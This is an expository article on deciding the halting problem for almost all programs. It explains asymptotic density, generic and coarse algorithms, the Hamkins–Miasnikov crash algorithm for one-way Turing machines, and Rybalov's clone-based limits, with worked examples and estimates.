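# Deciding the halting problem for most programs, and what it means for verifying typical systems

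## What it means to decide almost all instances

The halting problem is the task of deciding, from the text of a computer program, whether the program ever stops. No algorithm answers correctly for every program. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, though the name "halting problem" dates only from the 1950s. The problem is the standard example of an undecidable problem, meaning a yes-or-no question about infinitely many instances that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. In less familiar results from the last two decades, mathematicians have found algorithms that decide halting for almost all programs of certain kinds, or proved that no algorithm can. These results are consistent with Turing's, which rules out only an algorithm that is correct for every program. Whether an algorithm can decide almost all instances depends on which of several meanings "almost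 all" is given.

To prove that the halting problem is undecidable, suppose an algorithm H takes any program and reports whether it halts. We can then write a program D that obtains its own text, runs H on it and does the opposite of H's output. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "never halts", D stops. Either output is wrong, and H also fails if it never gives one.

The diagonal argument produces one program, D, built specifically to make H fail. Storing the right answer for D in a table would repair H for that program, but the repaired algorithm would fail on a new program built against it. Since a table can hold any finite number of answers, every algorithm must fail on infinitely many programs. Those programs could still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of two but only 20 among the first million positive integers. The diagonal argument doesn't show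 how common the failures are. Calvert, Cenzer and Harizanov (2018), in *Generically Computable Equivalence Structures and Isomorphisms*, make the same complaint about a neighbouring field, computable structure theory, where many results rest on adversarial and often ad hoc examples.

Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide which ones have it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program runs. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which can be decided by running it for seven steps.

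### Density, silence and error

Saying that failures are rare requires a measure of instance size, such as the number of letters in a word or the number of states in a machine, with only finitely many instances of each size. The asymptotic density of a set is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of instances of size at most n that belong to the set, if that limit exists. Counting only instances of size exactly n gives the same density whenever that version has a limit. A set of density one is generic, and its complement is negligible. For example, the odd numbers have density one half, and the powers of two are negligible.

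The share of instances outside a generic set can approach zero slowly, so Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, also define strongly generic sets, for which this share falls faster than any inverse polynomial in the instance size n. The papers that introduced the idea required the share to fall exponentially, but Gilman and colleagues relaxed the condition because the weaker one seemed enough for the same results. The speed matters in practice. If the share of exceptions falls as 1/√n, one instance in a hundred is still an exception at size 10,000. If it falls as 1/2ⁿ, fewer than one in 10³⁰ is an exception at size 100.

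An algorithm can decide almost all instances in two senses. A generic algorithm never gives a wrong answer, and it answers on a generic set; elsewhere it may run forever or report "don't know". A problem that has such an algorithm is generically decidable. A coarse algorithm always answers, and its answers are wrong only on a negligible set. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, proved that neither kind of solvability implies the other. Someone checking one particular program can rely on any answer from a generic algorithm, but an answer from a coarse algorithm may be wrong for that program, however small the overall share of errors.

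Jockusch and Schupp also gave two small constructions that show how much depends on where the hard instances are. The first starts with an undecidable set A of numbers, such as the numbers of the programs that halt, and encodes it as a set of strings of 0s and 1s that contains only the string of n zeros for each n in A. An algorithm that answers "no" to every string containing a 1 is never wrong, and it leaves only one of the 2ⁿ strings of length n unanswered. The new problem is therefore strongly generically decidable, although the algorithm gives no information about which numbers are in A.

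A second encoding of A includes, for each n in A, every string that begins with n zeros followed by a 1. Whether or not n is in A, the strings that begin this way make up 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of all strings. Because this share is positive, a generic algorithm would have to answer on at least one of them, and that answer would settle whether n is in A. Since A is undecidable, no generic algorithm exists for this encoding. Both encodings contain the same undecidable information but distribute it differently among the instances.

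Density is a property of sets. The usual measure of whether a single string is special or typical is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces the measure to independent work by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin between 1964 and 1966. It depends little on the choice of machine, because changing the universal computer shifts the complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings do not. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The all-zero strings that contained the undecidable set in the earlier example are compressible, so they are rare but easy to describe.

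### Where the idea came from

Researchers wanted to set rare bad inputs aside before these definitions existed. The usual first example is linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. George Dantzig's simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow until no neighbouring corner is better. Industry runs it hundreds of times a day for scheduling and transport, and it is almost always fast. In 1972 Klee and Minty published contrived instances on which it takes exponential time. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) points out that worst-case analysis therefore favours the ellipsoid method, which has a polynomial bound, even though it is not competitive in practice.

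The rarity of bad inputs among random instances does not fully explain the success of Dantzig's simplex method on real ones. In 1983 Smale, and independently Vershik and Sporyshev, proved what Gilman and colleagues summarise as a linear time bound for the method on all inputs outside a set of probability zero. According to *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), average-case analyses from those years have little relevance to the linear programs people solve, because real instances do not follow the distribution of the random ones. Spielman and Teng had the same concern in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. They measured the simplex method's running time on arbitrary inputs perturbed slightly at random, and showed that it is polynomial by this measure.

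The undecidable version came from group theory. A finite presentation of a group consists of a finite list of letters, each with an inverse, and a finite list of words that count as equal to the identity, the group's neutral element. The word problem is to decide whether a given word also equals the identity, that is, whether inserting and deleting the listed words, their inverses, and pairs such as aa⁻¹ can turn it into the empty word. In the 1950s Novikov and Boone constructed groups in which no algorithm can decide this for every word. In the 1990s Gilbert Baumslag's team working on Magnus, a software package for computing with groups, noticed that simple strategies still often did well on difficult problems.

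In *Generic-Case Complexity, Decision Problems in Group Theory and Random Walks*, Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues (2002) turned that experience into definitions and theorems. They needed a new notion because average-case complexity takes the expected running time over all inputs, and so requires an algorithm that always finishes. Their theorem on the word problem applies to a group that maps onto a simpler infinite group in a way that respects multiplication. If the simpler group's word problem is solvable in linear time, then a partial algorithm solves the original word problem in linear time on a generic set. The set is strongly generic if the simpler group is large in a technical sense, which holds whenever it contains a free group on two letters, in which nothing cancels except a letter against its own inverse.

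Boone's group, whose word problem is undecidable, shows how the method works. Some of its letters are named r₁, r₂ and so on. Given a word, the method deletes every letter except these and their inverses, then cancels neighbouring inverse pairs until none remain. This takes one pass through the word. If any letters are left, the method answers "not the identity"; otherwise it gives no answer. Any answer it gives is right, because the same deletion makes each of the group's defining words cancel completely, so any word equal to the identity must cancel completely too.

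A random word rarely cancels to nothing, because reading it letter by letter amounts to a random walk on an infinite tree, where more branches at every junction lead away from the start than back towards it. For the free group on two letters, where each step has four possible directions, fewer than one in a million words of length 100 cancel completely. A cruder map sends words to integers by counting a letter as +1 and its inverse as −1. With one letter and its inverse, about 8 per cent of words of length 100 add up to zero, and for words of length n the share falls only as 1/√n. The words that don't add up to zero therefore form a generic set, but not a strongly generic one. Kapovich and colleagues list this slow convergence among the limitations of their approach.

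The hard words in Boone's group have a very particular form, because Boone designed them to imitate another undecidable problem, and the test gives no answer on any of them. Another of the paper's examples shows how little a generic solution can mean. The product of any finitely generated group G, however intractable, with a free group on two letters has a word problem that is strongly generically solvable in linear time, because an algorithm can ignore the part of the word that belongs to G and test the rest. As Kapovich and colleagues put it, "we just erased all information about G". They also warned that a person may care mainly about some special infinite family of inputs, on which a generically fast algorithm need not be fast. *A Finitely presented group whose word problem has sampleable hard instances* (2016) describes such a family, made up of all the words over certain letters. Anyone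 can produce these words at random, and every partial algorithm for the group's word problem answers on only a negligible share of them.

Not every group has a generically decidable word problem, either. In *Algorithmically finite groups*, Miasnikov and Osin (2010) constructed infinite groups in which an algorithm can decide whether two words are equal only on negligible sets of words. Their groups need an infinite list of defining words, which a computer can enumerate. When Jockusch and Schupp (2016) surveyed the field in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, it was still an open question whether a finite list could have the same effect.

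Coarse solutions to the word problem, by contrast, are easy to find. In an infinite group with finitely many generators, the words equal to the identity form a negligible set. An algorithm that answers "not the identity" without reading the word is therefore a valid coarse algorithm, even for the groups of Miasnikov and Osin, but it has no obvious use.

### A first example: the Post correspondence problem

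In 1946 Emil Post proved that a problem that can be stated as a tile puzzle is undecidable. Each tile has a word on its top half and a word on its bottom half, and there are unlimited copies of every tile. The problem is to decide whether some row of one or more tiles spells the same word along the top and the bottom. For example, the tiles (a, ab) and (ba, a), placed in that order, spell aba on both lines. The problem is undecidable in the sense that no algorithm answers correctly for every finite set of tiles.

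Gilman and colleagues give a very simple partial algorithm. It checks whether any tile has one word that is a prefix of the other, meaning that the longer word begins with the shorter. If no tile does, it answers "no". Otherwise it gives no answer. The "no" is always right, because in any solution the top and bottom lines are the same word. Both words on the leftmost tile begin that word, so the shorter must be a prefix of the longer. For the tiles (ab, ba) and (b, aa), the algorithm answers "no" because the two words on each tile differ in their first letter.

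A short calculation bounds the failure rate. Let the alphabet have k letters, and let an instance of size n consist of n tiles with words of length at most n.

1. The number of available words, including the empty one, is W = 1 + k + … + kⁿ. An instance has 2n places for words, so there are W²ⁿ instances.
2. Fix every word except the upper word of the first tile. The lower word of that tile has at most n + 1 prefixes, counting the empty word and the whole word. So at most (n + 1)W²ⁿ⁻¹ instances have an upper word on the first tile that is a prefix of the lower.
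3. The same bound holds for each of the n tiles and for both directions, which makes 2n cases. Altogether the test gives no answer on at most 2n(n + 1)W²ⁿ⁻¹ instances.
4. Dividing by W²ⁿ leaves a failure share of at most 2n(n + 1)/(1 + k + … + kⁿ).

The numerator grows like n² and the denominator exponentially, so the problem is strongly generically decidable. For two letters and n = 20, the bound is 840/2,097,151, or about 0.0004, so the test settles at least 99.96 per cent of instances with twenty tiles and words of up to twenty letters. The bound is much weaker for small n. It is about 0.11 at n = 10, and at n = 5 it is 0.95, which is almost useless. Jockusch and Schupp reach the same conclusion for the same example with a slightly different count, which allows any number of tiles up to n.

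A bigger change in how instances are counted reverses the typical answer. Suppose the words have at most three letters, over a two-letter alphabet, while the number of tiles grows. There are only 15 possible words, so one random tile in 15 has the same word on both halves, which makes it a solution by itself. The chance that 200 random tiles include no such tile is about one in a million. Nearly every large instance is now a "yes", and the prefix test is almost never conclusive.

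Either way, the typical instance is trivial. The prefix test settles exactly those instances in which no tile can go first. It never checks a second tile, whereas Post's problem is hard because of long rows, where one line gets ahead of the other and the other may or may not catch up. A test can thus settle 99.96 per cent of instances without addressing what makes the problem hard. When an algorithm decides halting for almost all programs, it is therefore important to find out what those programs have in common.

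## Turing machines with a one-way tape: the Hamkins–Miasnikov theorem

Almost all programs for one standard kind of Turing machine crash early. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) used this fact in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* to decide the halting problem for almost all of these programs. Joel David Hamkins is a logician, and Alexei Miasnikov is one of the group theorists who had defined generic sets four years earlier.

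A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of cells, one cell at a time, and in this version each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. At every moment the machine is in one of finitely many states. Its program is a table with one instruction for each combination of state and symbol under the head. Each instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (left or right) and the next state. The machine starts in state 1, with its head on the leftmost cell of a tape full of 0s.

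The size of a program is its number of states, n, not counting the halt state. The halt state has no instructions, and the machine halts when it gets there. A table for n states has 2n entries, and each can hold any of 4(n + 1) instructions, because there are two symbols, two directions and n + 1 possible next states. So there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs with n states, which makes 64 for one state, 20,736 for two, 16,777,216 for three and 25.6 billion for four. Hamkins and Miasnikov give all programs of the same size equal weight, so drawing one at random amounts to filling in each table entry independently, with every instruction equally likely.

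The model also needs a rule for a left move from the leftmost cell. In this version, the head falls off the tape and the computation ends. Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count this as halting, because the machine never reached the halt state. This holds even if the instruction for that move specified the halt state as the next state.

Their theorem says that there is a set B of programs with three properties:

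1. B has asymptotic density one (the paper's term is asymptotic probability one).
2. An algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a given program belongs to B.
3. For programs in B, an algorithm decides in polynomial time whether the program halts.

The second property is more than generic decidability requires, because it lets the algorithm report within a known time that it has no answer.

### The algorithm, and a program traced by hand

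B consists of the programs that either halt or fall off the tape before repeating a state. An algorithm can check whether a program is in B by running it on the blank tape until it halts, falls off or repeats a state. It answers "halts" in the first case, "never halts" in the second and "don't know" in the third. A program with n states must reach one of these outcomes within n steps.

Here is the run of a program with three states.

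| Step | State | Cell | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | left | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | left | 1 (never reached) |

At the third step the head is back on the leftmost cell and moves left, so it falls off the tape. The machine has been in states 1, 2 and 3 once each, and the algorithm answers "never halts". The run used three of the six table entries. Each of the other three could hold any of 16 instructions, so 4,096 programs crash in exactly this way, and the algorithm gives the same answer for all of them without reading those entries.

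If the third instruction instead moves the head right and puts the machine in state 2, that state has repeated and the algorithm outputs "don't know". The machine read a 0 the first time it was in state 2, but now it reads the 1 it wrote in that cell, so its next move depends on an instruction it has not used yet. If that instruction leads to the halt state, the program halts at the fourth step. The machine would certainly run forever if its state, head position and whole tape all matched those at some earlier moment. A repeated state alone does not prove this, so "don't know" is the right answer.

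### Why almost every program gets an answer

The algorithm is clearly never wrong, so the main task of the proof is to show that B has density one. We can fill in each entry of the random table only when the machine looks it up. Until a state repeats, every instruction the machine looks up belongs to a state it has just entered for the first time, so the entry is still blank.

Suppose the machine has made k steps and has been in k + 1 different states. Of the n + 1 possible next states, k + 1 would be repeats, so the chance of avoiding a repeat at the next step is (n − k)/(n + 1). (The paper prints the denominator as n, but this error doesn't affect the limit.) If k stays fixed while n grows, this fraction approaches one, and so does the product of the fractions for all the steps up to k. For example, a random program with a million states has about a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through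 its first 100 steps without repeating a state.

The blank entry also determines which way the head moves. Half of the 4(n + 1) possible instructions move it left and half move it right. Until a state repeats, the head therefore follows a fair random walk, with each step independent of what the machine has done before.

In 1921 George Pólya published a result implying that a fair random walk on a one-way tape eventually falls off the end with probability one. Hamkins and Miasnikov quote the result without proof, but this case has a short proof. Let p be the probability that a walk starting on the leftmost cell ever falls off. With probability ½ it falls off at once. Otherwise it moves to the second cell, and it must get back to the leftmost cell and then fall off. Each part requires eventually getting one cell to the left of the current position, so each has probability p. That gives p =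 ½ + ½p², or (p − 1)² = 0, so p = 1.

To combine the two facts, suppose we want at least 99 per cent of programs to be in B. We first choose a number of steps k large enough that a random walk falls off within k steps with probability at least √0.99, or about 99.5 per cent. For that k, we then choose n large enough that at least the same share of n-state programs get through k steps without repeating a state. Each instruction's direction and next state are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and at least 99 per cent of n-state programs either fall off before repeating a state or halt first. The same argument works for every percentage below 100, so B has density one.

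A small change to the argument covers halting as well. The halt state is only one of the n + 1 possible next states, so the chance of reaching it within any fixed number of steps also goes to zero as n grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov therefore get a sharper theorem. For any fixed input, not just the blank tape, the share of programs whose head falls off the tape before they halt or repeat a state tends to one.

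### How slowly the exceptions disappear

Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that the share of unanswered programs approaches zero as n grows, but they do not work out how fast. Their proof gives a bound under which 99 per cent coverage requires k to be about 25,000 steps and n about 64 billion states. This bound is far too pessimistic, because most random walks fall off the tape long before step 25,000 and so don't have to avoid repeats for that long.

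A better figure comes from combining two standard approximations. What follows is a heuristic estimate and not a published theorem.

1. The share of random walks still on the tape after k steps is about √(2/(πk)). That is 8 per cent after 100 steps and 0.8 per cent after 10,000.
2. The chance that no state has repeated after k steps is about e^(−k²/2n). This is the birthday problem, with states in place of birthdays. The first repeat typically comes after a number of steps comparable to √n.
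3. The chance that the first repeat comes at step k is therefore about (k/n)e^(−k²/2n). The algorithm fails to answer if the head is still on the tape at that moment, so we multiply by the share in step 1 and add up over all k.
4. Replacing the sum by an integral gives 2^(1/4) · Γ(3/4)/√π · n^(−1/4), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(3/4) is about 1.225. This comes to roughly 0.82/n^(1/4).

By this estimate, the unanswered share falls to 1 per cent at about 46 million states. Each further tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many states, so reaching 0.1 per cent takes about 460 billion.

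For small machines we can add up the exact probabilities instead. The algorithm gives no answer on 25 per cent of one-state programs, about 29 per cent of ten-state programs and about 22 per cent of hundred-state programs, so the share rises at first. It is about 8 per cent at 10,000 states and about 2.6 per cent at a million.

B is therefore generic but far from strongly generic, since 1/n^(1/4) shrinks more slowly than 1/n. A cleverer algorithm can answer for more programs, for example by running the machine for a while after the first repeated state. But no algorithm can make the hard share vanish exponentially fast, whichever kind of tape the machines have, by a theorem of Alexander Rybalov's restated in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013).

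### Almost every program crashes

The head starts on the leftmost cell, and half of the possible first instructions move it left, so half of all programs of any given size crash on their first step. Among programs with many states, another eighth crash at the third step, and about 92 per cent have crashed by the hundredth. A program with 46 million states has a table of 92 million entries, but for half of such programs the algorithm reads only one entry.

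The algorithm very rarely answers "halts". By a calculation like the one above, the share of programs that reach the halt state before falling off the tape or repeating a state is about 1.7/n^(3/4), or roughly three in a million at 46 million states.

Hamkins and Miasnikov describe their theorem as an example of a "black hole", a small region that contains all the difficulty of a problem that is easy everywhere else. The description is accurate, but the region includes every program that completes a loop, and loops are the reason halting is hard to decide. The algorithm answers only for programs that stop or crash before entering any state twice, and a program cannot loop back to the same instructions without re-entering a state. The prefix test for Post's tiles had the same limitation, since it settled only puzzles in which no tile could go first.

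The theorem also depends on the tape's left end, and the share of programs that halt depends on whether falling off that end counts as halting. The paper does not count it, so the programs that halt have density zero, but they would have density one if it did. The machines behave the same way under both conventions, the halting problem is undecidable under both, and the algorithm works equally well, with only the wording of its answer changed. Under the paper's convention, even answering "never halts" without looking at the program is a valid coarse algorithm. The theorem is therefore not evidence that most programs halt, or that most do not.

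Other undecidable problems become easy for the same reason. A program can start with a natural number m on its tape, written as a row of m 1s, instead of a blank tape. It then computes a function whose domain is the set of inputs on which it halts. Two such problems are whether this domain is finite and whether it is cofinite, meaning that it includes all but finitely many numbers. Both are harder than the halting problem, in that no algorithm could decide them for every program even if it were given the correct answer to every halting question.

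Hamkins and Miasnikov settle these questions for almost every program by running it on a tape filled entirely with 1s. The sharper theorem applies to this tape too, so for almost every program the head falls off the tape before the program halts or repeats a state. By then the head has visited only finitely many cells. On any input with at least that many 1s, the program reads the same symbols and the head falls off in the same way. The program can halt only on shorter inputs, so its domain is finite and not cofinite.

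A computably enumerable set is one whose members a program can list one by one. These sets are exactly the domains of programs, so this result implies that almost every computably enumerable set is finite, if we count the sets through the programs that define them. If falling off the tape counted as halting, the same programs would halt on every sufficiently long input, and almost every such set would be cofinite instead.

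Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that results of this kind are sensitive to what counts as a program. They ask the reader to imagine basing the theory of computation on a suitable version of C++. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether a text with a syntax error counts as a program that computes nothing or as no program at all. But far more texts contain errors than compile, so if the faulty ones count, almost every program is trivial and all the interesting ones lie in a set of density zero.

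They also prove a more general version of the warning. Two sets of numbers are Turing equivalent if an algorithm with access to either one can compute the other, so they contain the same information. For any set of numbers and any density from zero to one, there is a Turing equivalent set with that density. One can build it by placing the original information on a very thin set of positions, much as Jockusch and Schupp did with their strings of zeros, and filling in the rest in a regular pattern with the desired density.

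### Other alphabets and grids

The theorem holds for one-way tapes with any finite alphabet, because the proof does not depend on the alphabet's size. Half of the possible instructions still move the head left, and the machine is still likely to enter a new state at each early step. The theorem also holds for machines with several one-way tapes if a single head reads the cells at the same position on all of them at once. Such a machine is equivalent to one with a single tape and a larger alphabet, in which each column of cells counts as one symbol.

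The theorem also holds if the tape is a two-dimensional grid covering a half or a quarter of the plane, with the head moving in four directions. A random walk on such a grid reaches the edge with probability one, and the rest of the proof works as before.

The grid can even fill the whole plane, as long as one cell is broken, meaning that the computation ends if the head lands there. Pólya showed that a random walk in two dimensions returns to its starting point with probability one, as in one dimension but not in three or more. It also reaches any other cell with probability one, including the broken one.

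The unanswered share may shrink extremely slowly as the number of states, n, grows. By a standard approximation, a walk that starts next to the broken cell has a chance of about π/ln k of missing it for k steps. States begin to repeat after about √n steps, and setting k = √n gives an unanswered share of about 2π/ln n. For that share to fall to 1 per cent, a machine would need about 10²⁷³ states. This is again only a rough estimate, but it illustrates how an algorithm can answer on a set of density one and still be of no use for machines of any size that could exist.

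### Two-way tapes

The proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, which many textbooks use, because the head has no edge to fall off. It also fails for a one-way tape if the machine keeps running after trying to move left from the leftmost cell, for instance with the head staying in place. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory, since results in computability theory do not normally depend on such details.

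Differences between kinds of machine normally don't matter, because each kind can simulate the others. A machine with a one-way tape can simulate one with a two-way tape by folding the tape in half and marking the fold, so that the head never goes over the edge. But programs that never go over the edge are a negligible set among all programs for a one-way tape. The algorithm could therefore fail on every translated program and the theorem would still hold, so the theorem gives no information about the original two-way machines.

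The same algorithm almost never gives an answer on two-way machines. In a machine with n states, the first repeated state comes after about 1.25√n steps on average, and the chance of reaching the halt state at each of those steps is 1/(n + 1). With a million states, the algorithm therefore decides roughly one program in 800. After the first repeat, the head no longer moves like a fair random walk, because the machine may be following instructions it has used before, on cells it has already written to. A proof for two-way tapes would have to deal with this phase, which the one-way proof avoids.

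A much weaker result holds for both kinds of tape. If no entry in a program's table leads to the halt state, the program never halts. There are (4n)²ⁿ such programs with n states, so their share of the total is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ. As n grows, this share falls towards a limit of 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. It is 16 per cent for five states and 13.7 per cent for a hundred. An algorithm can therefore search the table for the halt state and answer "never halts" if it finds none. Its answers are always right, and they cover more than an eighth of all programs.

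A slightly better test ignores states that the machine cannot reach from state 1 through any chain of instructions in the table. In a large random table, about 20 per cent of the states are unreachable in this sense. If s is the share of reachable states, the chance that none of them has an instruction leading to the halt state is about e^(−2s), which is also about 20 per cent. By this rough calculation, the test settles about a fifth of all programs without simulating them. Hamkins and Miasnikov ask whether there is always an algorithm that decides halting for more than half of all programs, and whether there is one that decides it for almost all.

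Neither question seems to have an answer yet for two-way tapes. Gilman and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they did not know whether a similar theorem holds for them. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described the problem as still open and turned to statements that depend less on the details of the machine. They used what they call optimal machines, which are programming languages in which no output needs a much longer program than it would in another language. Miasnikov and Ushakov (2016), in *Generic case completeness*, included the question in a list of open problems ten years after the original theorem.

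Machlin and Stout's figures for two-way machines do not answer the question, because they weight programs differently. In *The Complex Behavior of Simple Machines* (1990), they calculated that a random two-way machine halts with probability 0.465 and runs forever with probability 0.529, which leaves only about 0.007 unsettled. They too filled in the table as the machine ran, but whenever it needed a new instruction, they treated all the states not yet used as a single option. At the first step, the machine can halt, stay in state 1 or move to a new state, each with probability one third. If it stays in state 1, it keeps moving in the same direction over blank cells forever, so two thirds of the weight is settled after one instruction. When all n-state tables have equal weight, the same two outcomes together have probability 2/(n + 1), which is about two in a million for a million states.

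## Padded and normalized programs: Rybalov's theorems

No one knows whether an algorithm can decide halting for almost all two-way machines, but a stricter version of the question has been answered for both kinds of tape. In 2007 Alexander Rybalov proved that no algorithm decides the halting problem on a strongly generic set. This means that if an algorithm never gives a wrong answer, the share of n-state programs it leaves unanswered cannot shrink faster than every inverse polynomial in n. Some of the crash algorithm's slow convergence is therefore unavoidable. The proof doesn't use the tape, and it is valid for all Turing-machine models, as Astor (2014) remarks in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*.

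### The proof by clones

We can pad a program M with k states by adding states k + 1 to n with any instructions. No instruction in the original part leads to a new state, so the machine never enters one. The larger program therefore behaves exactly like M on every input, and we can call it a clone of M.

A clone of M has to agree with M in 2k entries of its table, and the other entries are free. Each entry has 4(n + 1) possible instructions, so the clones of M make up 1/(4(n + 1))²ᵏ of all n-state programs. For a fixed M, this fraction shrinks only polynomially as n grows.

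For a two-state program M and n = 100, each entry has 404 possible instructions, and a clone must match M in four entries. About one program in 404⁴, or 26.6 billion, is therefore a clone of M. There are about 10⁵²¹ programs with 100 states, so about 10⁵¹¹ of them are clones. An algorithm that left only one program in 2ⁿ unanswered would leave fewer than one in 10³⁰ unanswered at 100 states. That is too few to include all the clones, so the algorithm would have to answer for some of them. The same is true at every size from 28 states up, or from 192 states up if M has ten states.

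The general argument turns any algorithm that answers on a strongly generic set into one that decides halting for every program:

1. Given any program M, list its clones in order of size.
2. Run the algorithm on all of them in parallel, since it may run forever on some.
3. When it answers for one clone, give the same answer for M.

The third step always occurs because the exponent 2k stays fixed while n grows. The clones' share therefore shrinks only polynomially, and the unanswered share must eventually drop below it. But then the procedure would decide halting for every M, which Turing proved impossible.

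So every correct algorithm leaves all the clones of some program M unanswered. The proof puts no upper limit on the size of M. An algorithm could contain a table of the right answers for all programs with up to a thousand states and use it for their clones too. The theorem therefore gives no fixed exponent and does not rule out an unanswered share as small as 1/n¹⁰⁰.

Post's tile puzzle is also undecidable, yet the prefix test settles it on a strongly generic set. Cloning fails there because the words in a puzzle of size n can have up to n letters, so the number of possible tiles grows exponentially with n. With two letters and n = 20, only one instance in 4.4 trillion has a given tile in first place, and fixing each further tile divides that fraction by 4.4 trillion again. A test can therefore leave out every puzzle that contains a given hard one and still cover a strongly generic set. An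 extra tile may also allow a new solution, whereas a clone's extra states never affect its behaviour.

### Rice's theorem and amplification

A clone computes the same function as the original program, so the argument also applies to other properties of what programs compute. Suppose an algorithm decides such a property and answers on a strongly generic set. We could then decide the property for every program by trying clones. By Rice's theorem, this is possible only if all programs have the property or none do. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) proved a version of Rice's theorem for strongly generic sets in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*. (Alexei Myasnikov is the same person as the Miasnikov of the crash algorithm.) The crash algorithm can determine for almost every one-way program whether it halts on only finitely many inputs, but no algorithm can do so on a strongly generic set.

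In the same paper, Myasnikov and Rybalov turn cloning into a general method, generic amplification, for making hard problems whose hard instances are common. The method takes any undecidable problem and replaces each instance with a large set of instances that have the same answer. If each set's share of instances shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial, the new problem is undecidable on every strongly generic set. If the share stays above some positive constant, the new problem is undecidable on every generic set, and they call it super-undecidable.

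Jockusch and Schupp's second encoding keeps a constant share in this way, because it represents each number n by all strings that begin with n zeros followed by a 1.

Myasnikov and Rybalov also found super-undecidable problems that are not built from padded strings. They showed that some finitely presented semigroups, which are like groups except that letters need not have inverses, have a super-undecidable word problem. *Generic Case Complexity and One-Way Functions* (2008) introduces amplification to cryptographers because breaking a code should be hard for almost every key, not just a few. Super-undecidability is much weaker than what they need. It requires only that no algorithm's share of failures tends to zero, so a problem could qualify even if that share stayed at one in a billion.

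### Problems with almost no easy instances

Myasnikov and Rybalov went further and constructed absolutely undecidable problems, which are undecidable on every non-negligible set of inputs. An algorithm that never gives a wrong answer to such a problem can answer it on at most a negligible set of inputs. Their construction uses immune sets. An infinite set is immune if no algorithm can list infinitely many of its members without also listing a non-member.

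One example from Kolmogorov complexity is the question of whether a given string has a program less than half its length. Almost no string does, and among 100-bit strings the share is below one in 10¹⁵. But the strings without such a program form an immune set. If an algorithm could list infinitely many of them, a short program could run it and output the first listed string with more than a million bits. That program would be far shorter than half a million bits, which is impossible because no string on the list has a program less than half its length.

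A partial algorithm that is never wrong can therefore answer "no" for only finitely many strings and "yes" only for the very few that have a short program, which together form a negligible set. We can also state the question as a halting problem. For each string, there is a program that runs all programs up to half the string's length in parallel and halts if one of them outputs the string. Almost all of these searches run forever, but no algorithm can establish this for more than finitely many of them. A coarse algorithm succeeds by always answering "never halts".

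This hardness does not come from clones, because cloning an instance requires an infinite list of other instances with the same answer, and no such list exists for a string without a short program. Rybalov (2018) proved in *Generic Amplification of Recursively Enumerable Sets* that amplification cannot produce sets of this kind from any undecidable set, although these sets are also undecidable on every generic set.

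*From Bi-immunity to Absolute Undecidability* (Bienvenu, Day and Hölzl, 2012) shows how to recode any undecidable set as an absolutely undecidable one that contains the same information. The method uses the Walsh–Hadamard code, which engineers use to protect messages against errors. For every possible selection of a message's bits, the code records whether the number of 1s in the selection is odd or even. A three-bit message has eight selections, so its encoding has eight bits.

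Each bit of the code is a linear equation about the message. If an algorithm gives correct answers for a quarter of the code, the equations leave at most four possible messages, however long the message is. If it does so for one per cent, they leave at most 100. A fixed amount of extra information is then enough to identify the right message at every length, and so to compute the original set. If that set is undecidable, no algorithm can give correct answers for any positive share of the code. Jockusch and Schupp's strings of zeros put the same kind of information in a negligible share of instances, so the same undecidable set can be encoded as a problem that is trivial on almost all instances or one that is answerable on almost none.

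### Numbering the states in order

For ordinary Turing machines, the share of clones tends to zero as the number of states n grows, because any line of the program, even the first, can lead to any of the n states. Rybalov found that a mild restriction on the numbering removes this effect.

In a normalized program, an instruction for state i may lead only to states numbered up to 2i + 1, or to the halt state. Rybalov (2016), in *A Generic Relation on Recursively Enumerable Sets*, compares this to how a sensible person writes a program, with each new line referring to earlier lines or to a new one. The bound comes from numbering the states in the order the table first mentions them. The two entries for state 1 can mention at most two new states, which become 2 and 3. States 1 to i have 2i entries in total, which can mention at most 2i states besides state 1, so the highest number they can use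 is 2i + 1.

Every computable function still has a normalized program, because renaming the states puts any program into normalized form without changing the moves the machine makes on a given tape.

Clones are much more common under this restriction. An entry for state i has 2i + 2 possible next states and therefore 4(2i + 2) possible instructions, which makes 16 for state 1 and 24 for state 2. These numbers don't depend on the size of the whole program, as long as it has enough states for every permitted next state to exist. A clone of a two-state program must match it in two entries with 16 possibilities and two with 24, so one normalized program in 16² × 24² = 147,456 is a clone of it, at every size from five states up. In the unrestricted model, the fraction was one in 26.6 billion at 100 states and kept falling as the number of states grew.

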